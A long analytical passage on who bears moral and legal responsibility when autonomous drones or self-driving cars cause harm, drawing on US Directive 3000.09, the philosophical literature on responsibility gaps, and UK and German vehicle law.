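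Jamming also gives armies a reason not to choose the most cautious fail-safe, which is to have every drone return home when it loses its link. An enemy with a jammer could then send them all back. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that lethal autonomous weapons could operate where poor communications might stop traditional systems. This is a good argument for letting a drone finish an attack on a tank that its operator has already chosen, but a much weaker one for letting it search a town, because the need to overcome jamming doesn't make the drone better at recognising an ambulance.

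An operator who knows that the link is poor has less excuse than one whose link fails without warning. Suppose the link fails on one in five flights over a certain valley, the drone then searches for a new target, and it picks the wrong target in one of every 50 searches. That amounts to one wrongful attack in 250 flights. An operator might accept that risk for a single flight, but a hundred flights carry about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful attack, so a commander who orders them has to judge the risk of the whole campaign.

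If the drone were set to fly straight home over empty land when it lost contact, the army would lose some missions to the same poor link, but nobody would be in much more danger. A launch is reckless when a poor link is combined with a dangerous fail-safe, so the person who approves the launch has to know about both.

An operator can sometimes justify launching with a poor link, for instance if the truck's radar is guiding missiles towards a crowded city and there is no other way to stop it. If the operator reports the problem and a commander orders the launch anyway, most of the responsibility moves to the commander. A commander who chooses a weapon without a link so that nobody can be blamed for failing to stop it is still responsible for that choice, having had full control when making it.

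### What US policy requires

The main American rule for these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the policy Wood cited on training operators and switching weapons off. It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets an operator selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further help once activated. A drone that finishes attacking a truck its operator marked is semi-autonomous, and one that looks for a new target is autonomous.

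The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive's first version, included a sentence on semi-autonomous weapons carried by unmanned platforms, such as armed drones. It required designers to make sure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it, leaves this sentence out.

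| Situation | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous drone loses its link | Must not attack targets that an operator hadn't already selected | No separate rule, but the definition still limits such weapons to targets an operator has selected |
| Designers want a weapon that can select new targets | Senior officials must approve it before development and again before use, with some exceptions | The same, and the rule expressly includes weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes |
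| A weapon can't complete an attack within the time its commander and operator intended | Must stop or ask the operator | The same, with limits on area and other conditions as well as time |
| What testing and training should achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |

The deletion has a limited effect. Under the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously. A drone designed to search for new targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it would normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The 2012 version also required senior approval for such a drone, and neither version banned it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

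Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that "sufficient confidence" was a weaker standard than "ensure". That difference matters for the drone that loses its link and switches from the chosen truck to the one behind the trees. Its designers never intended it to select a target, so it still counts as semi-autonomous. The 2012 sentence explicitly required them to prevent the switch. Under the 2023 version, the Department relies on general requirements to test weapons and minimise failures.

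The directive's rule about stopping or asking also applies only when a drone can't complete the attack as its commander and operator intended. A drone without a link can't ask anyone, so in that case it has to stop. But if it can still reach the chosen truck in time and within the permitted area, the directive doesn't require it to stop just because the link has failed. The 2023 version lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, and explains that minimising failure doesn't mean never attacking.

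Both versions require the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. This duty covers planning, launch and supervision, and no one can escape it at one stage by pointing to a person at another.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive itself, which defines weapons that can attack without further intervention and sets out how to approve them. The official also said, more defensibly, that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command rather than the software.

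A commentary in War on the Rocks proposes dropping the language of loops, because it falsely suggests that someone is watching all the time, and emphasising the human judgement in authorising force before a weapon is deployed. This approach suits cases where the link is lost, since the authorisation may be the last decision anyone makes. But it puts a heavy burden on the person giving the authorisation, which means little unless they know what the weapon will do when its radio fails.

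On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

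The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers to deployment, but it also requires the AI that the armed forces adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link. The Pentagon could satisfy the definition by requiring such drones to return, or it could decide that control before the launch is enough. If it chooses the second, it should require whoever approves the launch to set a time limit, an area and a list of permitted targets that will still be acceptable when nobody can change them.

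## Can weak supervision leave nobody responsible?

When a drone loses its link, responsibility usually moves back to the people who planned the flight. But if they couldn't have foreseen what the drone would do, and no supervisor could stop it, it may kill someone without anybody being responsible. Two papers made the argument for this responsibility gap famous, one about learning machines in general and the other about weapons.

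### Machines that go on learning

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer tells the operator in a manual what the machine will do. Anyone who then switches it on accepts responsibility for the results, as long as it behaves as described. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes, because nobody expects that.

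A machine that keeps learning while in use doesn't fit this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover then drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer can argue that the method was sound and that the rover was relying on experience it had gained on Mars. Matthias thinks neither had enough control to be responsible.

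The programmer can't promise to remove such errors either. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes, because it learns that an option is bad by trying it.

Matthias thinks that supervision, which seems the obvious remedy, is increasingly impossible, either in principle or for economic reasons. The machine may have better information than its supervisor or work too fast for the supervisor to follow. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer, meant for places without an experienced pathologist. He points out that nobody would need the program if an expert could check every result.

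The economic reasons are weaker than the others because they depend on what someone is willing to pay for. A village clinic that has never had a pathologist has a good defence for relying on the program, but a city hospital that dismissed its pathologist to save money does not, and its managers are responsible for the mistakes the pathologist would have caught.

A machine's speed also doesn't always prevent supervision, because people can often supervise its results even if they can't follow its calculations. In another of Matthias's examples, a learning lift system leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody could check every decision such a system makes, but an attendant with a manual override would have had plenty of time to notice that he was still there and send him a lift.

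### The soldiers who had surrendered

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a case in which an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has identified them correctly and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. This would be a war crime if a human pilot had done it. Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible and rules out each candidate.

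The programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, whoever sent it into battle anyway took over the responsibility. And if the aircraft really makes its own decisions, the programmers have no more control over those decisions than parents have over what their children do after leaving home.

It seems more promising to hold the commander responsible, because armies already do so when a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and he thinks that the more independently a weapon chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it.

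The only remaining candidate is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishing it requires that it suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever suffer in this way. He compares these machines to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

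Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. If nobody can answer for the deaths of our enemies, he writes, we treat them "like vermin". He accepts that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects armies to give up this requirement as combat gets faster and enemies attack the communication links it depends on.

He also thinks the problem can return even when a person makes the final decision, if that person relies on a computer to tell friend from foe. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado was in roughly this position.

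### The argument step by step

Together, the two papers suggest the argument below. The right-hand column shows how having a capable supervisor on the loop affects each premise. A capable supervisor is someone who is watching, understands the situation and has time to stop the machine.

| Premise | With a capable supervisor on the loop |
|---|---|
| 1. A machine causes a harm that someone would have to answer for if a person had caused it. | Can still be true |
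| 2. People are responsible for a harm only if they had suitable control over it and knew, or should have known, that it was coming. | Can still be true |
| 3. The programmers lacked this control or knowledge. | Can still be true |
| 4. The commander lacked it too. | False if the commander could have told the supervisor to stop the machine |
| 5. No supervisor could have recognised the danger and stopped the machine in time. | **False** |
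| 6. The machine can't be morally responsible. | Can still be true |
| 7. Nobody else had the necessary control and knowledge. | Can still be true |

If all seven premises are true, nobody is responsible for the harm. A single capable supervisor is therefore enough to defeat the argument, however unpredictable the machine is. A supervisor can judge what the machine is doing now, so its unpredictability matters less to them than to people who have to judge it in advance. The drone operator with 35 seconds to press a button needed to know only that the drone had locked on to an ambulance, not why.

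If the supervisor is overloaded, exhausted or absent, premise 5 may be true. The argument then depends largely on whether the commander had enough control.

### A commander who controls the risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can control what an autonomous drone does even after ordering it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets without staying in contact. Under his strict test, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without that order.

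By this test, the commander doesn't control whether the drone bombs a particular truck, because in a slightly different situation the same order might have led it to bomb another truck, or none. But the commander does control whether people in the region face the risk of an attack by this drone, because they wouldn't face it without the order.

Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer can't control which of them dies, but nobody would accept this as an excuse. The killer has bad intentions and the commander may not, so Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, although everyone knows the rescue is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but still has to explain the decision.

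Himmelreich's reply is harder to apply to a harm that was foreseeable but very unlikely. Suppose tests show that the drone mistakenly attacks an ambulance once in every 10,000 strikes. A commander who has read the results orders a single strike, and the drone hits an ambulance. The reply still applies because the commander knew about the risk and controlled it. The commander therefore has to explain why the risk was worth taking.

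The explanation may be good. If the drone was meant to destroy a rocket launcher that was firing at a town, and the army's human pilots hit an ambulance once in every 1,000 strikes, the commander made a sensible choice and doesn't deserve blame. But if the target was an empty shed, even a risk of one in 10,000 was too high.

Matthias anticipated an answer based on statistics and rejected it. He wrote that even if we knew that 97% of lifts ran within 1% of their best performance, this would be no guarantee against errors. That is true, but responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. A company that knows its vaccine will seriously harm one patient in 100,000 still has to justify selling it, even though it can't say which patient will be harmed.

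A more serious difficulty is that almost any order carries a tiny risk of disaster. An officer who sends a truck to fetch bread controls the risk that its brakes will fail outside a school. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still count. Control alone can't settle who is responsible, so we must also ask what the person should have considered. A commander should consider a weapon's known error rate before using it, but an officer can usually rely on the mechanic who inspected the truck's brakes last week.

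Himmelreich holds the commander responsible for taking the risk, not strictly for the loss of this particular ambulance. Another commander who took the same risk and harmed nobody would be responsible for just as much. The victims' families might find this unsatisfying. But the commander can tell them who was responsible and what that person's reasons were, which is what Sparrow wanted grieving relatives to be able to find out about a death.

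### Is it reckless to use an unpredictable weapon?

Miller argues that politicians or commanders who deploy a weapon are responsible for the unjust harm that results if they knew, or should have known, that its behaviour was unpredictable and could be very harmful. The unpredictability is a reason to blame them rather than an excuse, just as a man who drives blindfolded is to blame because he can't foresee whom he will hit.

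This reply works only when using the weapon was unreasonable, and Miller doesn't think it always is. An army could prevent a weapon from learning during a mission, give it little firepower and a short range, and use it only around trenches that civilians left long ago. If a farmer secretly returns and the weapon kills him, the army may have taken all the care we could reasonably expect, and the commander might not deserve blame.

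*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) argues that responsibility must stay with the people who decide when and how to use force, and that a commander may also do wrong by rejecting a system that could reasonably reduce civilian harm. To decide whether a deployment was reckless, we therefore have to compare the weapon with what the army would otherwise have used.

Even a reckless commander is not guilty of everything a human pilot would have been guilty of. A pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers kills them deliberately, while a commander who sends out an unreliable aircraft may have hoped it would spare them. It would be unfair to punish this commander as though they had ordered the killing, so Sparrow is right that part of the usual blame is missing. The missing part is blame for deliberate killing, which no human committed here. The commander can still deserve severe blame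 for recklessness.

### Is the weapon more like a soldier or a dog?

Much of the disagreement about commanders depends on what people compare the weapon to. The legal scholar Crootof (2018) notes that the term "autonomous weapon system" encourages comparisons with ordinary weapons, and suggests that "autonomous agent" might be better. If we think of the weapon as an agent, we might compare it to a soldier. US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, so it may seem natural to hold them responsible for what the weapon does too.

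The main objection is that soldiers, unlike drones, can be held responsible for their own actions. If a sergeant kills a prisoner, the sergeant must answer for the killing and the lieutenant for any failure to prevent it. If a drone kills the prisoner, nobody is in the sergeant's position, and it may be unfair to give the lieutenant the sergeant's share of the blame.

The criminal law of command responsibility has similar limits. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, explains that a superior can be criminally responsible for a subordinate's crimes if the superior had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Spadaro argues that a weapon can't be a subordinate in this sense. A commander can't discipline a drone or hand it over to a court, and the drone can't commit a crime because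 it can't have the necessary guilty mind.

Two other lawyers, Buchan and Tsagourias, think the law could cover autonomous weapons. A commander can be liable even if the soldier who committed the act has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. They conclude that a forbidden act is enough, even if whoever committed it had no guilty mind. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine can ever form the necessary intent.

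Command responsibility can still apply to crimes committed by the people who operate the weapon, but weak supervision can prevent it from applying here too. The drone operator who missed the ambulance in the fifth hour of a watch didn't intend to attack it and probably committed no war crime. If so, the commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent the operator's crime. Ordering a watch so long that such a mistake was likely may therefore protect the commander from this charge, though not from moral blame.

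In *The Robot Dogs of War*, Baker (2021) suggests comparing autonomous weapons to mercenaries and military working dogs. A dog makes its own choices and sometimes surprises its handler, but we still know who is responsible if it bites someone.

A training tool for British defence staff, *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, develops Baker's comparison with the example of a neighbour's dog. If the dog bites a postman while you are looking after it, you have to answer for the bite, but your neighbour shares the responsibility if they knew the dog hated postmen and left that out of their note about its care. Similarly, a manufacturer that leaves an important weakness out of a drone's manual would share responsibility with the operator.

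However, handlers usually know their dogs much better than operators know their weapons. Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* points out that a working dog needs constant interaction with its handler to stay trained, and argues that a learning weapon would need continual training too. An operator who first sees a drone the morning after a software update has had no chance to learn how it behaves. The comparison is fair only if the army gives operators enough time with their weapons.

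It also doesn't show that every bite is somebody's fault. The training tool says there are "no circumstances" in which accountability for a dog is a problem. But *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate, reports that the philosopher Sebastian Köhler draws a different lesson from police dogs and racehorses. He thinks that if everyone has taken proper care, the harm can be an accident for which nobody is responsible. The two views are compatible if the handler always has to explain what happened but doesn't always deserve blame.

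### Is the gap new?

Some philosophers think responsibility gaps caused by machines are nothing special. Oimann describes Patrick Taylor Smith's argument that wars between human soldiers also routinely cause deaths for which nobody is accountable. This shows that autonomous weapons didn't create the problem, but they could still make it worse. If an army replaced soldiers who could explain their decisions with drones that couldn't, the fact that some deaths had always gone unexplained would be a poor defence.

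Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare a weapon to a bridge. Engineers must build a bridge to withstand certain conditions, and if it falls in an ordinary storm, somebody is at fault. But if it falls in a once-in-100-years storm, and protecting it would have been extremely expensive, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller would treat a death caused by a sufficiently reliable weapon the same way.

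Their comparison is helpful, but somebody still has to decide how reliable a drone must be. The people who use a bridge also benefit from its lower cost, whereas the patients in an ambulance usually gain nothing from an enemy's cheaper drone. Whoever decides that one mistaken attack in 10,000 is acceptable should be able to justify that decision to those patients.

Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. Oimann warns that such replies can miss the point if they only identify someone who did a different job badly. A careless engineer may be responsible for a drone's poor vision system, but we still want to know who is responsible for using the drone beside a hospital. Schulzke's approach is therefore most convincing when we can use it to identify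 the officer who chose where to use the weapon.

Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) goes further and rejects the idea of a machine that makes real decisions without being responsible for them. Robillard thinks an autonomous weapon is either a product of human decisions, like an institution, in which case people are responsible for what it does, or a genuine agent that could be responsible for itself. Sparrow's child soldiers are a good counterexample, because a ten-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions but we don't hold the child fully responsible for them.

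### Losing control without losing responsibility

Another response is to worry less about finding someone to blame and more about losing control. Suppose two armies use the same drones, and both hold the commander responsible whenever a drone attacks an ambulance. One army has capable operators who can abort the attacks, and the other has no operators. Responsibility is equally clear in both, but the drones without operators hit more ambulances.

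An army could therefore close the responsibility gap, perhaps by having an officer accept responsibility beforehand, without making anyone safer. Sparrow's own example supports this worry, because part of what he finds terrifying about an army of children is that "no one is in control".

Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, tie control to how the machine responds to moral reasons. On their account, a stop button is not enough if the weapon does not treat an ambulance differently from a radar truck. A drone that reliably turned away from ambulances would be better in this respect, even when its operator was not watching.

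Control cannot completely replace responsibility, because even the best drone will sometimes make a mistake, and the victims' families will want an explanation from a person. But if an army has to choose, people in an ambulance that a drone might mistakenly attack would presumably prefer a better way to stop the attack over a clearer rule about whom to punish afterwards.

### Nobody, several people or somebody unknown

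Investigators can fail to name one responsible person for very different reasons, and people often call all of them responsibility gaps.

Sometimes nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Suppose a weapon burns an ambulance, killing people, because of a fault that nobody could have foreseen. The operator had no time to react, the commander had chosen the safest available weapon, and the engineers had tested it thoroughly. If we think someone ought to be responsible for the deaths, this is a real gap in responsibility. Otherwise, it is a tragic accident.

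In other cases, several people meet the conditions but their shares of responsibility are unclear. Perhaps the commander ordered a five-hour watch, the operator spent a minute looking at a phone, and the manufacturer knew that the alarm was too quiet. All three did something wrong, so it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody is responsible, even though we may not know how to divide the compensation or whom to blame most. Oimann warns against confusing responsibility gaps with the "problem of many hands", which arises when many people contribute to a harm.

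Investigators may also know that one person is at fault but be unable to find out who. Suppose three officers share a password, and one of them switches off the drone's check for ambulances. Separate passwords and a record of every change would solve this problem. They wouldn't help with the unforeseeable fault, because in that case there is no guilty person to identify.

Weaker supervision mostly leaves several people responsible, without making clear how much responsibility each one bears. With a capable supervisor, we have an obvious person to question first. Without one, we have to look at who set the length of the watch, who gave one operator four drones, and who approved the flight without a reliable link. These may be different people who made their decisions months apart, and each may have assumed that someone else would catch the mistakes.

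Weak supervision can also make a responsible person harder to identify, especially if the missing supervisor would have been the only witness. But it leaves nobody responsible only if everyone who arranged the supervision had good reason to think it was adequate, or to go ahead even though it wasn't. An army that left a drone unwatched to save the cost of an operator can't use the lack of supervision to claim that nobody is responsible.

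## Can responsibility be assigned in advance?

After a drone burns an ambulance, investigators may spend months working out who approved the flight and who set the length of the operator's watch. It would be simpler to decide beforehand who will answer for such harm. A law can name the responsible person, or an organisation can write the duty into people's jobs. Engineers can design the machine so that someone is in a position to answer for it, and a volunteer can accept responsibility for whatever it does.

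Naming someone in advance doesn't make them morally responsible. Suppose a company that rents out robot mowers pays a retiree £50 a month to be its "responsible person". He has never seen the mowers and has no say in where they run. If one of them injures a dog, he could be legally liable for the vet's bill, but it would be absurd to blame him, because he meets neither the control condition nor the knowledge condition.

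### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* specifies who will be responsible for self-driving cars. The government can authorise a car only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. The Act therefore doesn't help people who have to supervise their cars, as Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee did, and British law would treat them as ordinary drivers.

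In an authorised car, the person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" when the self-driving feature is on. They could take control but are not doing so, and they commit no offence arising from the way the car drives. The immunity doesn't cover their own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge can still commit an offence. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, walking away from a badly parked car, or tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't.

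A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for keeping the car fit to drive itself. If the car does something that would be an offence if a person were driving, the government can order the company to prevent a repeat, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. Officials don't have to establish intent, because the Act requires them to assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind.

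The car may also be able to issue a "transition demand", which requires the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. The government must set rules that, as far as is practicable, make the period long enough for the person to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, give another signal when the time is up, and cope safely if nobody responds.

### One crash, before, during and after a handover

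Suppose Ruth's car is driving itself along a motorway when it detects roadworks it can't handle. It sounds an alarm and gives her ten seconds to take over. (The Act doesn't specify how many seconds.) At some point the car and a motorcycle collide, and the motorcyclist is hurt.

| What happens | Ruth | The authorised company |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm, the car drifts into the motorcyclist while Ruth admires the view | Commits no driving offence | Must answer for the drift |
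| Six seconds after the alarm, the car drifts into the motorcyclist before Ruth has touched the wheel | Still commits no driving offence | Must answer, because the car had to keep driving safely |
| Four seconds after the alarm, Ruth takes the wheel and swerves without looking | Can be guilty, like any other driver | Has little to answer for, unless the alarm was faulty |
| Ruth takes the wheel half a second before impact, when the car is already drifting | Is protected, unless she drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have in that position | Must answer for the drift |
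| After ten seconds, Ruth is still asleep, and the car slows down safely but the motorcyclist runs into it | Has lost her immunity, so a court can judge her as a driver who was asleep | Probably has a good defence |
| After ten seconds, Ruth is still asleep, and the car swerves instead of stopping safely | Keeps her immunity | Must answer for the swerve |

The last two rows differ because the UK Parliament restored the immunity for cases where the car fails to handle an unresponsive user as required. Even without immunity, Ruth is not automatically guilty of everything the car did, because the court applies the law to her own conduct, which was sleeping through an alarm.

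To rely on the immunity, Ruth has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her ten seconds had not run out, and she will probably need the car's data to do so. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to such data among the most significant unresolved issues for insurers, who also need to know whether a person or the software was in control. If Ruth argues instead that the car failed to stop safely, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

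These rules are fairer to Ruth than Uber's arrangement was to its safety drivers, who had to watch all the time and could expect almost no warning. But Ruth may still take the wheel before she knows a motorcycle is alongside. Whether the rules are fair in practice will depend on how long a period the government requires and whether courts take into account how little someone knows in the first few seconds after looking up.

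The Act changes Ruth's moral position as well as her legal one, because it removes her duty to watch. "I didn't see him" is now a good excuse for her, though it was a weak one for a supervisor. But suppose she happens to look up, sees the car drifting towards the motorcyclist with five seconds left to brake, and does nothing because she is curious to see whether the car will correct itself. She still commits no driving offence, but morally she is in much the same position as the man who walks past a drowning child, because Parliament can't remove her moral duty to prevent an injury she sees coming and could stop with a tap on the brake.

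### Cars with nobody in charge

A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so the Act allows the government to license an operator with "general responsibility" for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. If a power cut left hundreds of taxis waiting for advice, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco, the licensed operator would have to explain the delay, not the agent who was busy with another car. This puts the duty on whoever decides how many agents to employ.

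The companies that fill these roles must be of good repute and good financial standing. Financial standing matters because an injured motorcyclist may need compensation, but it has no bearing on blame. The penalties can also apply when nobody at the company was careless. So the Act mainly creates liability here, and we still have to ask which managers knew about a fault before we can blame anyone.

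The Act comes closer to moral responsibility in its rules on safety information. The government can require a company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company gives false information relevant to safety, or withholds information it had to provide, the nominated person commits the same offence unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consented to or connived in the offence is also guilty. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. This rises to 14 years for an aggravated offence, which applies if the correct information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident and someone then dies or is seriously injured in one.

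The nominated person is much better off than the postman. The company needs their consent to nominate them, and they can escape conviction if they did the job carefully. Accepting the nomination would still be unwise without the power to demand test results from the engineers.

### Germany's technical supervisor

A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a person is named to oversee each one. This person, called the "technical supervision", must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres when it gets stuck. They can work remotely and don't have to watch the vehicle constantly, but must respond when it signals a problem. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must put itself into a safe state, normally by stopping. It must also refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has approved it.

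The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must maintain it and make sure that someone supervises it. The keeper is also liable for most injuries the vehicle causes, whether or not anyone was at fault, and its insurance must cover the technical supervisor. An injured cyclist can therefore get compensation without proving that the supervisor made a mistake.

This division is sensible. The supervisor has limited duties and some real control, so we can blame them for approving a manoeuvre without looking at the picture. The keeper pays for accidents that are nobody's fault. But a company could give one supervisor far too many vehicles, and the supervisor would then be named in law for delays caused by the company's staffing. In that case, the keeper's duty to arrange proper supervision should count for more.

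### What was in force by late 2026

The German rules have applied since July 2021, but most of the British ones were not yet in force in June 2026, including those on authorisation, licensed operators and the user-in-charge. The government can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The consultation on the draft ran until 9 September, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. Later that month, the industry expected wider deployment from 2027.

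Some other parts of the Act have taken effect. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software (Digital Policy Alert, *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*). Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*).

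Marketing restrictions begin on 7 January 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) describes their apparent aim as drawing a clear line between cars that drive themselves and cars that only assist a driver. The restrictions should help drivers like McGee, whose jury heard that the name "Autopilot" had misled people. In the meantime, a British driver who lets go of the wheel and stops watching the road has no immunity, however good the software is.

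### Designing a machine that somebody can answer for

A law can make someone responsible in advance who turns out to know nothing about the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start with the machine and the people around it, and ask what makes a person suitable to be held responsible. They set two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Their tracking condition requires the machine to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the moral reason not to attack a truck with an ambulance beside it. The condition applies to the people and the machine together, so a drone that can't recognise an ambulance might still meet it with the help of an operator who can.

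The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the machine to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others can rightly hold that person responsible for those effects.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) links the tracking and tracing conditions to the two parts of Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, reasons-responsiveness and ownership. Tracking applies reasons-responsiveness to machines. Tracing similarly adapts ownership, because it requires a person who can regard the machine's behaviour as theirs to answer for.

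Neither condition requires anyone to be watching. Suppose a drone has lost its link on the way to a radar truck. Its engineers designed it to break off the attack if it detects an ambulance near the target, and tests in similar terrain showed that it nearly always does. The commander has studied the tests and knows that the drone can miss an ambulance covered in mud, and that the families of any victims would be entitled to an explanation. The drone meets both conditions, even though nobody can reach it.

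Now suppose another drone has a perfect link, and a new recruit is watching it. The recruit has orders to press the abort button if a red light comes on, but the light only shows low fuel. Someone is on the loop, but the presence of an ambulance doesn't affect whether the attack continues, and the recruit doesn't understand what they are supervising. If the officers who set up this arrangement don't understand the drone either, the arrangement fails both conditions.

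If the first drone does hit a muddy ambulance, the commander can't claim ignorance. It had rained all week, and the commander knew what mud does to the drone's detector. The commander bears real moral responsibility because of what they knew and chose. Signing a form to say they had read the test report would not make them responsible in the same way if they hadn't understood it.

### Whose reasons, and how much control?

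A machine can respond well to the wrong person's reasons. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a scale that runs from reasons close to the machine's operation, such as a driver's wish to overtake, to more distant ones, such as society's wish for safe roads. A car that drives at 100 mph because its owner is late tracks the owner's reasons well. The tracking condition is therefore useful only if someone decides which reasons should take priority, and the engineers shouldn't have to decide that alone.

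One way to turn the idea into rules is to write "if-then" statements, an approach Calvert takes from Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the human control it needs. For example, if a weapon attacks vehicles in a town, then a person must approve every attack. If it shoots at missiles over an empty sea, then human supervision may be enough. Other weapons may only need to be confined beforehand to a limited area and task, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call "boxed autonomy".

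Calvert and colleagues tried to measure control over automated driving in 2024. Their model divides the driving system into the driver, the vehicle and the traffic around it, then estimates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, which gives a score for the tracing condition. A carmaker could learn from a low driver score, before selling the car, that drivers don't understand what they are supposed to supervise.

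The score would be less useful after a crash. It doesn't measure tracking, so a car that fails to brake for children could still score well because its engineers understand it thoroughly. It also can't show whether a particular driver was asleep. A company might be tempted to use the scores to find the most convenient person to blame.

Tracing can also pick out someone with too little power. The engineer who designed the drone's detector may understand it better than anyone, but have no say in whether an army flies the drone over a muddy road. It would be fair to ask the engineer about the detector, but not the choice of road. In a related criticism, Calvert faults an earlier framework for weapons for concentrating on the operator and leaving out many other people who influence what a weapon does.

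### Accepting responsibility for surprises

Even a commander who understands a drone well can't foresee everything it will do. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard think it would be unfair simply to assign responsibility for the surprises. They propose that an army should use an autonomous weapon only if someone knowingly accepts this responsibility in advance. They call this a "moral gambit", in which the person hopes nothing unforeseen will happen but agrees to take the blame if it does.

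The person must have a real choice about accepting responsibility, so it can't come automatically with a rank. They must also understand the weapon and where the army will use it. Taddeo and Blanchard want armies to support these people by buying interpretable systems, keeping records, weighing the risks before each use, repairing damage from mistakes and auditing the whole process.

They allow an officer to accept blame in advance only for weapons that are not meant to kill or permanently injure people. With a lethal weapon, the officer would be risking other people's lives, and being willing to take the blame doesn't make that acceptable.

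Suppose a captain sends an autonomous drone to disable the electronics of an enemy radar. The drone succeeds, but it also knocks out a nearby clinic's generator in a way nobody predicted. The captain had accepted responsibility for surprises, so can't avoid it by saying that this one was unforeseeable. The captain has to explain the decision and help to put things right.

It is harder to see how the captain's agreement could create blame. If a woman guarantees her brother's loan and he gambles the money away, she owes the bank, but she hasn't gambled anything. A promise can oblige someone to answer or pay, but it can't change what they knew. If it was reckless to use a poorly understood weapon so close to a clinic, the captain deserves blame with or without the agreement. The agreement is useful mainly as evidence that the captain knew about the uncertainty.

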